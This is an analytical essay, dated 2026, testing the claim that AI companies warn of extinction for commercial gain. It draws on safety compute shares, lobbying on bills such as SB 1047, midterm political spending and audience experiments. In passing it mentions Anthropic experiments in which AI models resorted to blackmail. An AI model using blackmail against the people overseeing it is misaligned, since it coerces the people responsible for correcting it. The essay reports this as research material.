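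A company's research budget is a better guide to its priorities than its essays. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. Safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself. In 2024, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had asked companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

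The comparison is unfair in some respects. Anthropic counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work, which lowers the safety share. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development") reports. A hundred people studying how a model reasons might use a tiny fraction of the computing that ten people need to train one. The share of staff or spending would be more informative, but Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety.

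Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace, which amounts to admitting that competition affects how it divides its computing power. The company deserves some credit for publishing a number that makes it look bad, since a company interested only in its image would probably have withheld it.

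In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team disbanded within a year, and former staff told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that amount. The pledge was more generous than OpenAI's current 20% figure for monitoring, which is a share of the computing used by the monitored work. If that work used a tenth of the company's computing, for example, the monitoring would use only 2%.

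Published research gives another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, a count posted on an online forum, found that safety research made up a steadily falling share of Anthropic's publications and concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on work from around 2023. The safety teams may have published as much as ever while the product teams published more, so the fall doesn't prove that Anthropic lost interest in safety.

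### Who would have paid for each law

Most companies say they favour regulation, so their positions on particular bills are better evidence of their views than their speeches. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials in a private paper that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, and argued against treating general-purpose AI as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, then said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Time magazine published the 2022 paper that June. The final law did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk.

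California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was a clearer test, because it dealt with catastrophes and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued for enormous harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules on frontier AI should be federal and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. The Obsolete Newsletter, whose author is writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, concludes that few of the companies' arguments against the bill hold up.

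Anthropic first asked legislators to change the bill, including by removing the state's power to act against a company before any harm had occurred. After they made many of the changes, Amodei gave the bill only weak support, although he thought AI might go catastrophically wrong. He wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered his own company. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

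California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before the vote. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable European or federal arrangements. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Both companies eventually welcomed it, although Anthropic's Jack Clark had worried that an early version was too broad and might hurt smaller firms.

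| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | In favour | Against, or seeking to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose AI as high-risk, 2022–23 | Makers of general-purpose models | No frontier developer prominently | OpenAI, Google |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | Musk; Anthropic, mildly, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| SB 53, 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI, in part |
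| Federal law to override state AI laws, 2025–26 | Nobody in the industry; it would lift costs | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic |

OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed costs on them and left start-ups alone. That is ordinary self-interest, but it is the opposite of the regulatory capture that Marc Andreessen describes. Large companies using fear to shut out start-ups should have welcomed the bill and asked California to extend it to everyone. Brian Judge's comparison with ExxonMobil fits better, since OpenAI supported regulation in general but opposed this bill.

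Anthropic's record is mixed. It supported laws that apply to itself, which counts against the idea that it only pretends to want regulation. But SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety policy, so the law required less new work from it than from a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic's support for limits on chip exports to China is better evidence of regulatory capture, because those limits burden only its Chinese competitors and Nvidia.

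A company could also gain an advantage without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest laboratories could present themselves as the safest choice for investors and partners and so build "a wall or a moat" against smaller rivals. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complained that the companies were writing their own auditing standards and not asking the center for more oversight. His complaint applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, since both have promised to give evaluators access on terms the companies helped write.

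### Money in the midterm elections

In the 2026 congressional elections, two groups of political committees spent heavily on opposite sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave it $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Public First Action supports stricter rules and opposes a federal law that would override state rules. It had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

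| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules instead of state laws | Stricter rules |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

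Anthropic's $40 million donation is hard to reconcile with the theory that the company warns of extinction for publicity and expects no regulation to follow, because a company with that plan would not pay to elect the people most likely to regulate it. But the donation was only about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and it bought influence over what the rules will say. It is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic wants certain laws than of why it wants them.

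OpenAI's position is more awkward because its executives were calling for federal safety rules while a group that its president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund was spending millions to elect opponents of restrictions. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money personally, and Brockman has written that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports that he also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's political committee. He made that donation while the administration was promising lighter rules. Donations of this size are much better evidence of what Brockman wants from Washington than his signature on a voluntary safety agreement.

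Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million, but OpenAI employees objected in internal messages that his involvement was damaging the company's reputation and might drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) ("Fearing an exodus of talent to Anthropic"), which relays a report by Semafor. Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes his reply that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He cancelled the second payment.

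This is the clearest case in which people who stayed at a company changed what its leaders did. It also supports the promotional explanation's claim that a reputation for safety is worth money, since it helps a company recruit researchers. But that benefit exists only because many of the researchers these companies want to hire really care about the danger.

### The companies that dismiss the risk

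Most of the companies with the most to gain from higher AI valuations don't issue extinction warnings, though we would expect them all to if the warnings raised their value. The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed the public statements of the heads of the largest technology firms in 2024 and found that only Musk explicitly called AI an existential risk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company's value had grown about eightfold in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg had said that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid.

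Companies can also have commercial reasons to reduce public fear of AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which the newsletter cites, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook might harm the world. Nvidia has an even simpler motive to dismiss the warnings, since a slowdown would cut orders for its chips.

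The positions were closer by September 2026, but the old difference remained. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei wanted both government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Huang and Altman argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Zuckerberg thought laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

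Meta's behavior is hard to square with the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to promote their products. Critics can exempt Nvidia and Amazon by limiting the theory to companies whose main product is a frontier model, since a company that sells chips, or shopping and cloud computing, doesn't need to make one model look frighteningly powerful. But Meta trains large models, has spent heavily to catch up with OpenAI, and would gain as much as anyone from looking dangerous, yet its leaders have usually played the danger down. This may be because Meta gave away many of its models for other people to modify, a strategy that strict rules would have hit especially hard. But if the theory is that each company says whatever suits its business, it no longer predicts that sellers of AI will warn, and almost any statement would fit it.

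Leaders' beliefs from before they had a business to protect predict their positions better than financial interest does. Altman, Musk and Shane Legg of DeepMind had all called AI a threat to humanity by 2015, and their companies' leaders later warned of extinction. Zuckerberg and Bezos were dismissing the idea years before ChatGPT. People in the same company also disagree. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction in the same period that his chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Their financial interest was much the same, so it can't explain why only one of them signed.

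Altman fits the suspicion of opportunism better than any other leader. His 2015 warnings came when he was about to raise money from Musk. In November 2023, when he had a successful product and regulators were paying attention, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and with public alarm at its height, he called even a 10% risk of extinction "unacceptable". A commenter on the newsletter argued that Altman had talked up the risk to win support for OpenAI and stopped when stopping became more profitable. The newsletter's author thinks Altman probably believed what he said in 2015, but agrees that this has happened at least once in the industry.

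## Experiments on how audiences respond to extinction warnings

For an executive to gain commercially from warning about extinction, the warning would have to make AI look more powerful, make people want it or invest in it, or draw their attention away from the harm AI already does. Researchers can test for these effects by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and comparing their responses with those of people who didn't see it.

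### Concern about present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest of these tests. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British. They read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

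Participants then rated each kind of outcome on up to three measures. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was whether the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how much it would matter if it did.

The extinction headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms.

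| Rating of present harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, first study | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, third study | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, third study | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, second study | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third study | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, second study | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
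| Impact, third study | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is statistically reliable. The seventh, the impact rating in the second study, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. A critic could fairly cite that drop as evidence of distraction, but the third study was larger, used the same impact scale and found a slight rise. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to +0.4, so it could have missed a small distraction effect but probably not one as large as the second study found.

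Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

However, the control group read nothing, so the experiment didn't test what happens when extinction headlines displace other news. On a newspaper's front page, an extinction story may take the place of one about deepfakes. The more relevant comparison would be between people who read about extinction and people who read about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individual people, but says it leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

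### Whether danger makes AI look useful

The rise in perceived capability gives some support to the idea that warnings make AI look powerful, but the question was about AI's power to do harm, not its usefulness. Hoes and Gilardi also realised after their first study that the question might mix up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be.

A smaller experiment comes closer to what a company would want to know. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it hardly does. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's article about experiments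 in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

After reading the packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Their views on AI as a worker did not change overall. These views were measured with six questions about whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace human experts and human company. The combined score on these questions was about seven times as probable if the packet had no effect as if it had one.

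The individual answers were less clear. Among those with an opinion, the share who thought AI would be at least as good as human doctors fell from 35% to 31%, while the share who expected AI to replace human experts rose by nine percentage points. The group was too small for either change to be convincing. The second change is the only hint in this experiment that frightening material makes AI look more able to do a job, and people may well expect AI to replace them without wanting to buy it.

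Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, so the change could have come from people answering differently the second time. That is unlikely, because in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI, the rating of its effect on society rose by 0.05 to 0.13 points and confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The Doomsday packet's negative effect on opinions of AI is therefore slightly larger when measured against those groups than in the before-and-after figures.

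Warnings about ordinary errors can also reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 384 people who received information about the risks of using language models for health questions rated their trust in the models at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 among 116 people who did not receive it. The difference is moderate, but the experiment concerned health advice rather than extinction, and it measured trust in the models, not in the companies that make them. Admitting to a danger might make a company seem more honest but its product less reliable, and a cautious customer such as a bank might care about both.

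People who think warnings of danger help sell a product sometimes cite research on television. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent programmes, an effect often compared to forbidden fruit. There are good reasons to doubt that AI extinction warnings work the same way. Someone who picks a violent film wants the violence, and the label helps them find it, but a firm that buys an AI system to answer its customers' emails does not want a catastrophe. Some people also resent the label because it sounds like an authority telling them what not to watch, whereas Evan Hubinger's post did not tell anyone to stop using Claude.

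### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

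About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. The main question was the direct one about extinction or disempowerment that AI Impacts asks researchers, with the added assumption that companies go ahead largely unimpeded. People chose between seven broad bands, and the median answer rose by one band, from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

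Those who had known least about the subject moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' row reflects two people changing their minds. The rest of the pattern fits the idea that the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them and leave the others roughly where they were. Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, left open whether learning about AI safety changes people's beliefs. In that survey, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, agreed that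 people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. At Harvard, some newcomers did change their beliefs within about an hour. However, the Harvard survey asked about familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just been persuaded might have decided that they had known very little before.

The study's greatest weakness is that it had no control group. A second audience that heard a different talk and answered the same questions would have shown how much people's answers change anyway. Listeners knew what Soares hoped they would say, and anonymous polling only partly removes the pressure to agree. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the change. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, but it compares their result only with the assumption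 that rises and falls were equally common, so it would be just as high if listeners had changed their answers out of politeness.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, its median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Even so, the event is a useful example of how a warning can affect listeners when the speaker has no AI to sell. Soares runs a non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his book argues that nobody should build superintelligence.

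### Support for regulation and for a pause

Warnings could still help a company if they led to rules that suited it, or hurt it if they led to a slowdown. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that she ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. A control group read nothing about AI risk, while the others each read an article about catastrophic AI written to be frightening, hopeful or both.

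The frightening article raised people's estimate of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9% called existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Readers found the frightening article less credible. People who thought regulation would work supported it more.

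Roniger warns that it was her first study of this kind and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used a single article for each tone, so something other than the tone may explain the differences. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* likewise concluded that media coverage can raise awareness of the risk, and found that people who were more aware of it widely supported government involvement.

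These results point to a risk for a company that wants to frighten people. Fear increases support for a licensing agency, which might suit a large developer, but it also increases support for a pause.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by messages about children. Extinction came last of six themes overall and did not do well in any age group.

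Because the method forces people to choose, it shows which message is weakest but not whether a weak message has any effect. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues take the result as advice to campaigners, but it matters just as much for the theory that companies warn of extinction on purpose. In the earlier valuation model, warnings about jobs were the better advertisement, on the assumption that they were less likely to lead to a binding slowdown. If voters care much more about jobs than about extinction, warnings about jobs might be more likely to lead to one. A cynical company would then prefer to talk about extinction, because that would sound momentous to investors without moving most voters.

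That is probably the best argument a critic could draw from these experiments, but it needs an extra assumption. Voters who are angry about jobs may ask for retraining, taxes or protection from dismissal, none of which stops a company from training its next model. People who fear extinction have much more reason to ask for that training to stop, as Roniger's readers did.

### Longer exposure and more powerful audiences

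All of these studies measured opinions within minutes or hours of one reading or one talk. In ordinary life, people encounter extinction warnings over years, mixed with news, films and their own use of chatbots, and they hear friends laugh at them. Hou and colleagues point out that effects too small to detect in one session could matter if they accumulate. The effects could also wear off, and Pew's figures for public concern were flat from 2023 to 2025, which gives no sign that repeated warnings simply add up. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments began after a year of such headlines, so they measured the effect of a few more warnings rather than of first exposure.

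The samples don't include the people who matter most to the distraction argument, such as editors and legislators. An editor who assigns two reporters to superintelligence and none to biased welfare software can change what millions of readers know without changing how any of them would answer a survey. A legislator can hold only a limited number of hearings. To test for distraction among these people, researchers would have to count the stories, bills and grants on each subject and see whether the numbers for one fall when those for the other rise.

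The experiments also didn't study investors. None asked anyone to buy an AI product or invest in an AI company, so the claim that talk of extinction attracts capital rests on argument and on share prices that moved for several reasons at once. Members of the public are a poor substitute for fund managers, who read a warning alongside revenue figures and care mainly about its effect on future profits. A direct test would give professional investors versions of the same prospectus that differ only in whether they warn of extinction, mass unemployment or neither, and ask them to bid with real money.
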